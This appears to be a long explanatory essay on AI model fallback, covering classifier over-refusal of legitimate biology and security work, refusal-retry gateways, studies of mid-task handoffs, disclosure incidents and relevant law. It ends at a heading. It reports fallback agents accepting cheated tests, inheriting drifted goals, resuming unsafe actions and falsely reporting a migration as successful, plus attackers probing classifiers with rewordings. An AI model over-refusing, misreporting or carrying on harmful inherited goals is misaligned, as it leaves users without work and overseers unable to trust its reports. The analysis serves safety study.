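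OpenAI measured the precision of its monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult cases. Of the content the monitor flagged, 37.1% of user prompts and 24.1% of model responses were truly high-risk or harmful. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch as many dangerous requests as possible. The monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses.

When a classifier wrongly flags a legitimate request, falling back to a weaker model does less harm than refusing, because the user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. A developer can therefore accept a broader classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

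Biology is particularly hard for a classifier because useful and dangerous work can look the same. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for acceptable content, consulted experts, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new version still catches nearly all the harmful and dual-use requests, as Anthropic intended, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standards.

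SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The other sessions were probably concentrated among people who work on biology or security, so the average understates how much fallbacks affected them. Even after the August update, Anthropic didn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026).

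Safeguards have persistently flagged legitimate security work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, lists ordinary defensive tasks that triggered warnings in Codex, such as assessing a known vulnerability in a software library or reviewing how a system stores its passwords and keys. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its safeguards also produce more false positives in cybersecurity than in biology. As of September 2026, it charges for biology refusals even if the model has produced no output, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale. It doesn't charge for equivalent cybersecurity refusals, and says it chose the billed categories because they produce few false positives.

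Mistaken flags can also affect later requests. After a switch, Claude's apps stay on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. At OpenAI, a high volume of apparently risky requests can trigger extra checks on everything an account sends to Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to biology or security.

Verification programmes can restore much of the lost usefulness. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the settings for approved defenders. Sol improved from 5% to 90%. An unapproved defender would gain little from switching between Astra and Sol, because the standard safeguards stop both models from doing most of the work they are able to do on these tasks.

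### When a gateway tries another model after a refusal

A gateway can create the opposite problem by treating a refusal as a failure. If the first model refuses, the gateway sends the request to a second, and if that one refuses too, to a third. Each extra model is another chance for a harmful request to succeed.

Suppose three models refuse 99%, 95% and 80% of harmful requests, and their refusals are independent. The chance that at least one of them complies is

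1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80) = 1 − 0.7524 ≈ 0.25

The first model on its own would comply with 1% of harmful requests, but the chain complies with about 25%.

| Model | Refuses | Share of all harmful requests that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 1.0% |
| Second | 95% | 5.0% |
| Third | 80% | 18.8% |

Real models' refusals aren't independent, since a request that one model recognises as harmful is probably obvious to others too, but this makes little difference here. If the stronger models refused everything that the weakest one refused, the chain would still comply with 20% of harmful requests. If no two models ever failed on the same request, it would comply with 26%. In either case, the third model mostly determines this percentage, although an operator may have added it only for rare outages.

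If the gateway keeps trying models until one complies, the chance of a harmful answer is also the same whether the safest model comes first or last.

Whether a gateway mistakenly resends a refused request to another model can depend on how the provider reports the refusal. Anthropic returns a classifier refusal as a successful response labeled as a refusal. A gateway that looks only for error codes would pass the refusal on to the application. OpenAI's API returns an error when it blocks a suspicious cybersecurity request, so the same gateway could resend that request to another model.

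Resending a request to another company also makes it harder for providers to act against abusive accounts. Someone who repeatedly asks one provider for attack code may lose access, but if a gateway spreads the requests across several providers, each one sees only some of them.

Anthropic limits this risk in its own API by publishing a list of permitted fallback models for each primary model. A developer can accept Anthropic's recommendation for each category of refusal or name up to three models from the list. If the primary model and every fallback refuse, the user gets the last refusal.

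The same multiplication applies to a list of permitted models, since each added model is another chance that a request will be answered. The calculation treats all answers alike, but an answer from a model that can't do much damage may be acceptable. Anthropic designed its system so that Opus 4.8 would answer some requests that Fable 5 refuses. A general gateway doesn't ensure that its fallback models are less capable, so the third model in the chain could be as good at the dangerous task as the first and refuse less often.

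A list of permitted fallback models controls only the switches between models that the developer's own service makes. After Anthropic returns a refusal, the application can send the same request to any other company's model.

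## What changes when the model is switched partway through a task?

A fallback model that takes over partway through a task has to continue another model's unfinished work, while one that answers the first message of a conversation has the same information the primary model would have had. The chat format labels earlier answers as the assistant's own, whichever model wrote them, so the fallback model inherits any mistakes and promises in them. It also inherits any changes the primary model made to files or databases. A safety test that starts with a fresh conversation doesn't check how the fallback model handles what it inherits.

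Models only sometimes notice that they didn't write an earlier answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of inserted text that contradicted the model's preferences.

Long tasks are more likely to include a handoff. If each call to the model has a probability *q* of causing a switch, independently of the others, the probability of at least one switch in *n* calls is

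1 − (1 − q)^n

If each call has a 0.1% chance of a handoff (*q* = 0.1%), a 10-call task has about a 1% chance of at least one handoff, and a 200-call task has about an 18% chance.

### How a handoff affects the next answer

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every handoff among nine models from several developers. One model wrote all but the last answer in a conversation, and another wrote the last. They used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. CoQA conversations consist of questions about a passage, and the researchers scored the tenth answer by how closely its words matched the reference answer. Multi-IF conversations add requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them.

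For each conversation *e*, they calculated

δ(e) = s_AB(e) − s_BB(e)

where *s_AB* is the score when model A writes the early answers and model B the last one, and *s_BB* is the score when B writes them all. Both scores come from the same conversation, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The average of δ over the 200 conversations is the effect of the switch. The table shows some of the largest effects, in points out of 100.

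| Early answers | Last answer | Benchmark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | +10.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-IF | −6.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-IF | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | CoQA | +4.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | CoQA | −4.5 |

Of the 72 possible switches, 16 (22%) had a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 (25%) on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four significant effects on each. Nine of the 16 significant effects on CoQA were improvements, as were 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF.

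An improvement here is measured against the second model working alone, so the user may still be worse off than without a switch. On CoQA, GPT-5.2 scored 75.0 alone and GPT-5-nano scored 68.9. When GPT-5-nano took over from GPT-5.2 for the last answer, it scored 70.0, so the user lost most of the stronger model's advantage. On Multi-IF, part of the gain may come from the stronger model's early turns, which affect the final score.

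The CoQA results also show how an earlier mistake can persist after the model is switched. The second model could still read the original passage, but Khraishi and colleagues think it sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking them against the text.

They then split the average effect of each switch, Δ, into parts:

Δ_AB = μ + α_A + β_B + ε_AB

Here *μ* is the average effect of all switches. The prefix influence, *α_A*, is how much model A's earlier answers help or harm whichever model comes next. The suffix susceptibility, *β_B*, is how much model B gains or loses from a history it didn't write. The remainder, *ε_AB*, is specific to the pair. Without this remainder, the formula explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF, so an operator with nine models could roughly estimate the risk from 18 scores instead of 72.

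However, a model's susceptibility on one benchmark correlated only weakly with its susceptibility on the other (about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for prefix influence). An operator who tests how well a fallback model takes over customer service chats therefore learns little about how well it would take over a coding task.

Khraishi and colleagues did not measure safety. Neither benchmark tests refusals, so the effect of a switch on them could be quite different.

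### Why recorded runs misjudge a switch

Researchers can try to estimate the effect of a switch from logs, without running the models again. They take a recorded run by one model, substitute another model's recorded output at some step, and assume the rest of the run would have been the same. This works for single questions but fails for agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next.

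*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured the size of this error with two small Qwen models on real software bugs. The experiment stopped a run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the same files in a fresh environment, and let the other model continue. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point, which showed how much runs vary without a switch.

When the smaller model took over early, only 8% of the recorded steps after the switch were still valid, compared with 74% in the control. When the larger model took over early, 3% were still valid. Runs diverged less after late switches, but only 39% of the steps were valid when the smaller model took over late, compared with 86% in the control.

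Five switches changed whether the agent solved the task, while none of the 359 control runs did. In two of the five, the smaller model took over a task that the larger one had solved alone, and failed. Gonuguntla also predicted the results from logs. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. These findings about outcomes rest on very few cases, because the models on their own solved at most 3% of the tasks. The evidence that runs diverge quickly is much stronger.

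### How much history the new model needs

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs between stronger and weaker models on 500 coding tasks. The new model always received the edited files, but the researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation it could read. The table shows the share of tasks solved when the weaker model took over, averaged over several switch points in the first half of a typical run.

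| | Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model throughout | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Handoff with full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Handoff with the stronger model's summary | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Handoff with files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model throughout | 54.6% | 63.6% |

A weaker model that takes over a task does better if it can read what the stronger one did, but a stronger model taking over from a weaker one did worse with that history. Sol, the stronger model, solved 67.5% of the tasks that Luna had begun when Sol received the full history, 79.7% when it received only the files, and 83.7% when it did the whole task itself. An outage can therefore keep lowering quality after it ends, when the primary model returns and has to work from the fallback model's history.

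A new model can recover some missing history by inspecting the files, but this takes work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and gave their work to successors. A typical Qwen successor needed 99 actions and tool results when it had only the files, 41 with the complete log, and 55 with structured notes. The successors also solved somewhat more tasks with the extra context, but some of these gains were not statistically significant.

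An operator may have to summarize the conversation if the fallback model can't hold all of it. This is a safety risk because the summary can leave out rules that appear nowhere in the files. In tests of coding agents, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that the first summary dropped about one of a task's three rules against cheating. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case where a summary omitted a user's condition and the agent then deleted 10 emails without approval. The model didn't change in either case, so a summary alone can cause this failure.

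### What Anthropic's system passes on

Recent Claude models store their reasoning in separate blocks, which the application sends back with each request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, none of the permitted fallback models can read the blocks of a model whose classifier refused a request. Anthropic's API leaves those blocks out without returning an error, so the fallback model answers without that reasoning. If the conversation later returns to the primary model, that model can read both models' reasoning.

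Some models also don't accept system messages, which carry the developer's instructions. Anthropic tells developers to leave these messages out of requests to such models, so a fallback model might never receive a safety rule that a developer added in one.

A classifier can also stop the primary model in the middle of an answer. If the application streams the answer, meaning it shows the text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from that text. Otherwise, the API removes the partial answer and the fallback model starts the answer over.

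The fallback model may not see every instruction to run a tool that the primary model issued in the interrupted answer. Anthropic tells developers to drop such an instruction from the history if the tool runs in their own application, and to keep it if the tool runs on Anthropic's servers and has returned a result. Dropping an instruction prevents the fallback model from waiting for a result that will never come, but it can also hide an action that the application has already carried out.

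After a switch, the API sends later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if the developer still has fallback turned on. This avoids paying for the same refusal repeatedly. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so requests may go back to the primary model at any time.

The setting also doesn't cover calls to a model from inside a tool, so a main agent could continue on the fallback model while a subagent handling part of the job stops at a refusal.

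### Safety behaviour after a handoff

No published study appears to test whether a weaker model that takes over a stronger model's conversation refuses harmful requests or resists prompt injection as well as it does from a fresh start. The closest evidence comes from studies of models that take over bad work, usually from a weaker model.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check and repair the work, tell its team, and make no false claims about it. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 89% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 55%. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 were almost equal, at 64% and 63%. The researchers counted only tasks that a model could solve alone, so a lack of basic ability probably doesn't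 explain these failures. A fallback model that behaves well when it starts a task itself may still accept false records left by an earlier model.

A model that takes over a task can also inherit the previous model's wrong goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, then sent messages urging them to favour the environment. The newer models kept to the profit goal when they worked alone, but several of them pursued the wrong goal when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, so size alone didn't determine the result. Most models also recovered in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room.

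*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) found that agents that rarely caused harm on normal tasks often did so when they resumed an unsafe task already in progress. The results show that an agent can treat a pending action as approved simply because it is in the task history. The researchers wrote these histories to be dangerous, so the study doesn't measure how often an ordinary fallback would cause harm.

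*Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) reports that repeated switching often weakened refusals in an experimental kind of handoff that passes on a model's internal state instead of text. Commercial services that send the conversation as text don't use this kind of handoff.

The fallback model may also have to resist a prompt injection that the primary model already ignored, because a malicious web page read before the switch may stay in the history. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a related danger in which agents with long-term memory may save an injected instruction as a rule and follow it in a later session.

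### A half-finished database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 2 million customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent copies them in 200 batches of 10,000. It then has to check the new table and ask a manager for permission to delete the old one.

The primary model finds damaged dates in batch 87 and skips it, planning to repair the records later. It mentions this plan only in its reasoning. Just after it instructs the application to copy batch 121, a classifier flags its answer by mistake. The application runs tools as soon as an instruction arrives, so it has already copied the batch.

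The fallback model can't read the primary model's reasoning, so it doesn't know that batch 87 is missing. It also can't see the instruction to copy batch 121, so it copies that batch again. If the new table accepts duplicates, the total is

200 − 1 + 1 = 200 batches

The new table therefore has the expected 2 million records. The fallback model compares the totals and reports success, and the manager lets it delete the old table. The company has now lost 10,000 customers' records unless it has a backup, and another 10,000 appear twice in the new table.

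Nobody attacked the system, and the fallback model had no harmful request to refuse. The manager's approval was not an effective safeguard either, because it relied on the fallback model's report. If a summary had also left out the approval rule, the agent might have deleted the table without asking.

Gonuguntla suggests handing work to a weaker model after the stronger one has done most of it. That may suit a coding task whose result someone can still reject. In this migration, the deletion is the most dangerous step and comes last, so a late switch leaves it to the model with the least information about the earlier work. An hour on the fallback model could be enough to finish the migration.

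The agent could avoid this failure by recording every finished and skipped batch in a file. KC and Budathoki tested structured notes with fields for changed files, test results, uncertainties and the risk of undoing a change. They also told the new agent to treat the notes as evidence and check the actual state of the work. In this case, the new agent would need to compare the individual customer numbers in the two tables, because the totals match.

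## What are users told when a weaker model answers?

If the manager in the database example had known that a different model took over at batch 121, they might have asked for a closer check before approving the deletion. Some AI services announce every switch in the chat. Others tell users at launch that switches can happen, but leave them to work out when one has happened.

A general disclosure helps people decide whether to use a service, but to decide how far to trust a particular answer, they need to know which model produced it. In each of four incidents between August 2025 and August 2026, users of Claude, Codex or ChatGPT did not get this information at the time, or reported that they did not.

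### Forms of notice

| Form of notice | Who normally sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the chat | The person using the product | It may mention a delay or restriction but not the new model |
| Label on the answer | Users who look for it | It may show the model the user chose, not the one that answered |
| Model name in the API response | The developer's software | Users see it only if the developer displays it |
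| Status page | People looking for the cause of a problem | It doesn't identify the affected answers |
| Launch post or system card | Customers and researchers who read it | It describes what can happen, not what did |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, users of Claude's apps whose requests trigger a fallback get a message in the chat that names the new model. Developers who use the main API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have turned on fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and nobody can turn it off, but the software records an event each time.

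Developers who turn on fallback get a detailed record from Anthropic. The response names the model that answered, a marker in the content gives both models' names and the refusal category, and a list shows every attempt.

An application can still misreport the switch. If a classifier stops the primary model partway through a streamed answer, the stream has already begun with the primary model's name. Software that reads only that name credits the whole answer to the primary model. Later turns can go straight to the fallback model, and they contain no marker because no model refused on those turns. An application that shows a notice only when it finds a marker would report the first switch, then show nothing while the weaker model kept answering for up to an hour.

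Many people use a model through another company's product. Patients who use a clinic's advice chatbot, for example, may not know that it runs on Claude, so they depend on the clinic to tell them about a switch to a weaker model.

People who use a developer tool can check which model is running, if they think to. Vaughan gives Codex users a command that prints the model's name. Codex also records model changes in its session logs. Vaughan warns companies with compliance duties that their sessions may have run on a different model from the one they configured.

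Status pages reach people who are already looking for a fault. On 20 July 2026, the supplier of GPT-5.3-Codex returned intermittent errors to GitHub, a code-hosting company that offers the model to its own users. GitHub reported in its incident log, *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), that it was rerouting traffic automatically. A developer who read the log could tell that some requests had been rerouted that day, but not which ones.

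Published test scores can also combine the work of two models. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, but a classifier stopped it in 20.9% of its trials and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic discloses this, but someone who saw only the headline score wouldn't know it. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the same test, and Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%.

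### Anthropic's misrouted requests in summer 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic published a postmortem on 17 September that traced the problem to three bugs, one of them in routing. From 5 August, the routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens, which would let the model read much longer inputs.

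At first, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same type of server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

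The other two bugs affected how servers generated text. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

These requests reached the right model on badly configured servers, so a correct model label would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company began rolling out a routing fix on 4 September and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on its live systems. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Affected users got this explanation about six weeks after the first misrouted requests.

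### Codex users moved to GPT-5.2 in February 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it warned near the end of its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, that it might automatically send requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. Benchmark scores in the same post suggest that users could notice the difference. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 62.2% for GPT-5.2. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 37.9%.

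A week later, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber described turning on detailed logs and finding GPT-5.2's name in a response from 12 February. The name came from OpenAI's server, so the log is good evidence that a switch happened, but it doesn't show how many other people were affected. The subscriber later wrote that the problem had come back, apparently even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

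Other users disagreed about the cause. One commenter on a Hacker News post by usefulposter blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged some users, and said OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. Another commenter called it stealing to charge for one model and provide a worse one.

In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pasted what appears to be a statement from OpenAI. It describes plans to notify users in every Codex product when a cybersecurity check has rerouted them. If the statement is genuine, OpenAI began rerouting requests before it had built the notifications.

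By late April, according to Vaughan, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. But users who saw one banner that Vaughan quotes learned only that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity risk and that responses might take longer. They could easily have expected the same model to answer more slowly. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users decide whether to switch models.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard in June 2026

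Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible from the start, and Anthropic promised in its launch post to inform users every time one occurred.

Another safeguard was not visible to users. It covered requests for help with work on frontier AI models, such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), infrastructure for training across many machines, or AI chip design.

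The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, states that under this safeguard "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Press accounts differ on this point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable would default to a less capable model. An earlier article in Fortune correctly reported that the model still responded, but less effectively.

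The original card gave three examples of how Anthropic would limit Fable's help:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding instructions that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a service can then apply to selected requests.

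The model label would therefore have been accurate, since Fable 5 did write the answer. But that Fable 5 had been altered, so test results for the ordinary Fable 5 or for Opus 4.8 would not show how it behaved.

Such changes can have side effects. Early prototypes of Anthropic's safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress. Anthropic was tracking distress out of concern for the model's welfare, and it found no increase with the version it launched. The reasoning failures matter for safety because they show that an intervention meant to limit help on one subject can disrupt a model's reasoning more generally.

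Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It disclosed the policy in a 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the launch post did not mention this category.

AI researchers noticed within a day, and many objected. On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," and warned that users might see more false positives. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Fallbacks for requests flagged as frontier AI development are now as visible as those in the other categories, but the restriction remains.

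### The argument over hidden safeguards

Anthropic argued for secrecy in a statement that Willison quotes. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so release it quickly with very few false positives.

A notice helps attackers learn faster which rewordings get past a classifier. Suppose one rewording in ten gets through, so an attacker needs ten attempts on average. With a notice, the attacker knows at once whether each attempt worked, and ten attempts might take a few minutes. Without one, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which in AI development can mean running a training experiment that takes hours. A developer who shows the notice may therefore have to flag a wider range of requests to catch small changes in wording, and that will include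 more legitimate work.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* called this security by obscurity, meaning protection that fails once an opponent understands it. The commenter expected Chinese developers to spend a few hours studying the pattern, then treat a weakened answer exactly like a refusal. The few hours is a guess, and a subtly weakened answer could be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. But a large laboratory has the resources to run many comparisons, and a student or small company usually doesn't, so secrecy may work best against the people who pose the least danger.

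A hidden false positive also wastes more of the user's time than a visible one. Suppose a broad, visible safeguard wrongly flags 100 researchers, and each loses ten minutes moving to another model, for a total of about 17 hours. A narrow, hidden safeguard wrongly flags only ten, but each spends two eight-hour days searching their own work for a fault that came from the model, for a total of 160 hours. Counting only false positives would make the hidden safeguard look ten times better, although in this example it wastes more than nine times as much time.

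The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at a nonprofit, objected mainly to the deception. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model which automatically becomes less intelligent without telling the user is misaligned by definition. He could no longer trust Fable in his own field. This distrust can extend well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because any AI researcher who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether a hidden safeguard caused it. A researcher who tested Fable on AI development tasks could also unknowingly publish a score for the altered model.

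Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company said the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and to protect the lead of the US and its allies in AI chips. It also said its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Lambert thought the policy looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for frontier work and give everyone else access.

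In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's reasons for the restriction legitimate, even if some are commercial, but considers concealing it a serious mistake. Lambert asked at launch why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for other subjects. Anthropic adopted that design two days later. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

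Later evidence also weakens the argument about false positives. By September 2026, the safeguard for frontier AI development was visible, yet Anthropic listed this category, like biology, among those in which it measured few false positives. The number could be low partly because few people do this kind of work. Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category, as it does for biology, which makes probing more expensive without concealing anything from honest users.

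### Reports of a false label in ChatGPT in August 2026

In late August 2026, several ChatGPT subscribers reported on OpenAI's forum that they had selected a GPT-5.6 model but received answers from GPT-5.5 mini. They had inspected the data sent between their browsers and OpenAI's servers, and it recorded both the requested model and a "resolved" model.

In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user reported selecting GPT-5.6 Thinking with extended effort for a request on 23 August, but the resolved model was GPT-5.5 mini. The user also said ChatGPT had shown no message about a usage limit or a fallback. Another subscriber, who started the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, could use GPT-5.6 Thinking normally but got the mini model after selecting GPT-5.6 Pro.

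Some users accused OpenAI of displaying a false model name. One wrote in the same thread that hovering over answers from the mini model showed the label "5.6 Sol". In *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*, a Plus subscriber similarly complained that the screen showed GPT-5.6 while the network data listed a mini model.

The forum threads contain no independent check of these users' reports. The reports are still fairly strong evidence of a switch, because several people found the same mini model's name in data from OpenAI's servers after selecting different GPT-5.6 models. The evidence about the label is weaker, and it is weak evidence of any intent to deceive, because software that copied the user's selection onto each answer would produce a false label after any switch.

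OpenAI staff first said they were investigating, then deployed a fix that helped some users. One user found that routing had returned to normal on the afternoon of 26 August, Shanghai time. Someone who was apparently also on OpenAI's staff later closed *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, explaining that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of "account activity", even on a paid subscription. They said access would return once the activity stopped, but that staff could give no further details about the checks. The reply didn't address the complaint about the label.

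OpenAI's official help page *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists failed logins, access from unknown locations and recent account changes as possible reasons for a "temporary downgrade". These triggers differ from an overload, a usage limit or a risky request because they depend on who OpenAI thinks is using the account.

One user's experience fits that explanation. ChatGPT silently downgraded the user for about four days before it showed a banner warning that someone else might be using the account. The user had been on a VPN, which can make logins appear to come from unfamiliar places. Turning it off and following the security instructions didn't help. Switching to a new account with a new subscription got rid of the banner, but the user said ChatGPT still gave instant, error-filled answers to a hard astrophysics question.

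OpenAI could show the correct model name while keeping the rules for its account checks secret. The secrecy is understandable, because a thief who knew the rules could avoid them. But a legitimate owner who selects extended thinking for a question about drug doses needs to know when a mini model answers instead, even if OpenAI finds the account suspicious.

Users had described similar problems before. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a forum thread about the previous generation, one subscriber reported getting answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking for two weeks after choosing GPT-5.5 Thinking. Another later wrote that the problem seemed to have stopped.

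### What the law requires

No general rule in European or US law requires a company to announce every change of AI model. Several broader rules can apply, depending on what the service does, who bought it and what the seller promised.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It doesn't require a notice when the backup takes over, but providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If a hiring tool has a less accurate fallback model, employers who are given only the primary model's accuracy wouldn't know how accurate the fallback is.

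The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An ordinary chat assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so these dates do not normally affect it. Article 50 requires companies to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require them to disclose which model is answering.

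EU consumer law applies more directly to a chatbot subscription. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 covers changes to digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. Beyond what is necessary to keep the service in line with the contract, a company may change it only if

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it,
- the consumer pays nothing extra, and
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

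If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then normally cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

These rules fit a permanent replacement better than a switch for one answer, because a court might not treat a brief fallback as a change to the service. The consumer could instead argue that the service failed to match its description, which the directive also forbids. Remedies include a repair, a price reduction and, for serious failures, cancellation. A subscriber who paid for GPT-5.6 Pro and got a mini model for several days would have a better claim than someone who got one weaker answer during an outage.

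In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it normally presumes that an express claim is material.

A false model label would be easier to challenge under this test than silence, because the label is an express claim about the product. The FTC also expects companies to put important qualifications where consumers will notice them, so one paragraph in a 319-page system card may not be enough to correct a misleading impression or protect a company that secretly weakened its answers.

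Regulators have acted against companies that reduced performance without telling customers. The FTC sued AT&T in 2014 for selling "unlimited" mobile data and then slowing the connections of customers who passed a monthly threshold. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million and to disclose such restrictions prominently. In 2020, France's consumer protection agency announced a €25 million fine for Apple, which had not told iPhone owners that software updates could slow phones with ageing batteries. Apple slowed the phones to prevent sudden shutdowns. Neither case involved AI, but they suggest that a company with a good reason for reducing performance still has to tell its customers.

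Providers also rely on their own terms. OpenAI's closing reply in August referred users to its Terms of Use, and its help page lists shared login details as a possible violation. Terms like these can justify restricting an account, but that doesn't entitle the provider to mislabel the answers. Under Article 19, it also matters whether the contract itself gives the reason for a change, and a sentence about a "temporary downgrade" on a help page may not be part of the contract.

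Business customers generally can't use EU consumer rights, so they depend more on the terms they negotiated. A company that needs a particular model, for example because it tested only that one for a medical product, could ask for a contract that bans substitution or requires the service to return an error instead. If the company advertises answers from a named model but leaves fallback turned on, its advertising can become false when the provider switches models.

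## Can outsiders detect a silent substitution?

A contract that bans substitution helps a customer only if the customer can tell when the provider breaks it. In the incidents involving Codex and ChatGPT, users found the substitute's name in data from the provider's own servers, but a dishonest provider could put a false name there. An auditor who doesn't trust that name has to infer from the answers which model produced them.

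Auditors can usually detect a provider that replaces a model completely. They have much more trouble detecting one that replaces it for 5% of requests, or for one busy hour a week, which is closer to how services use fallback models.

### The statistical problem

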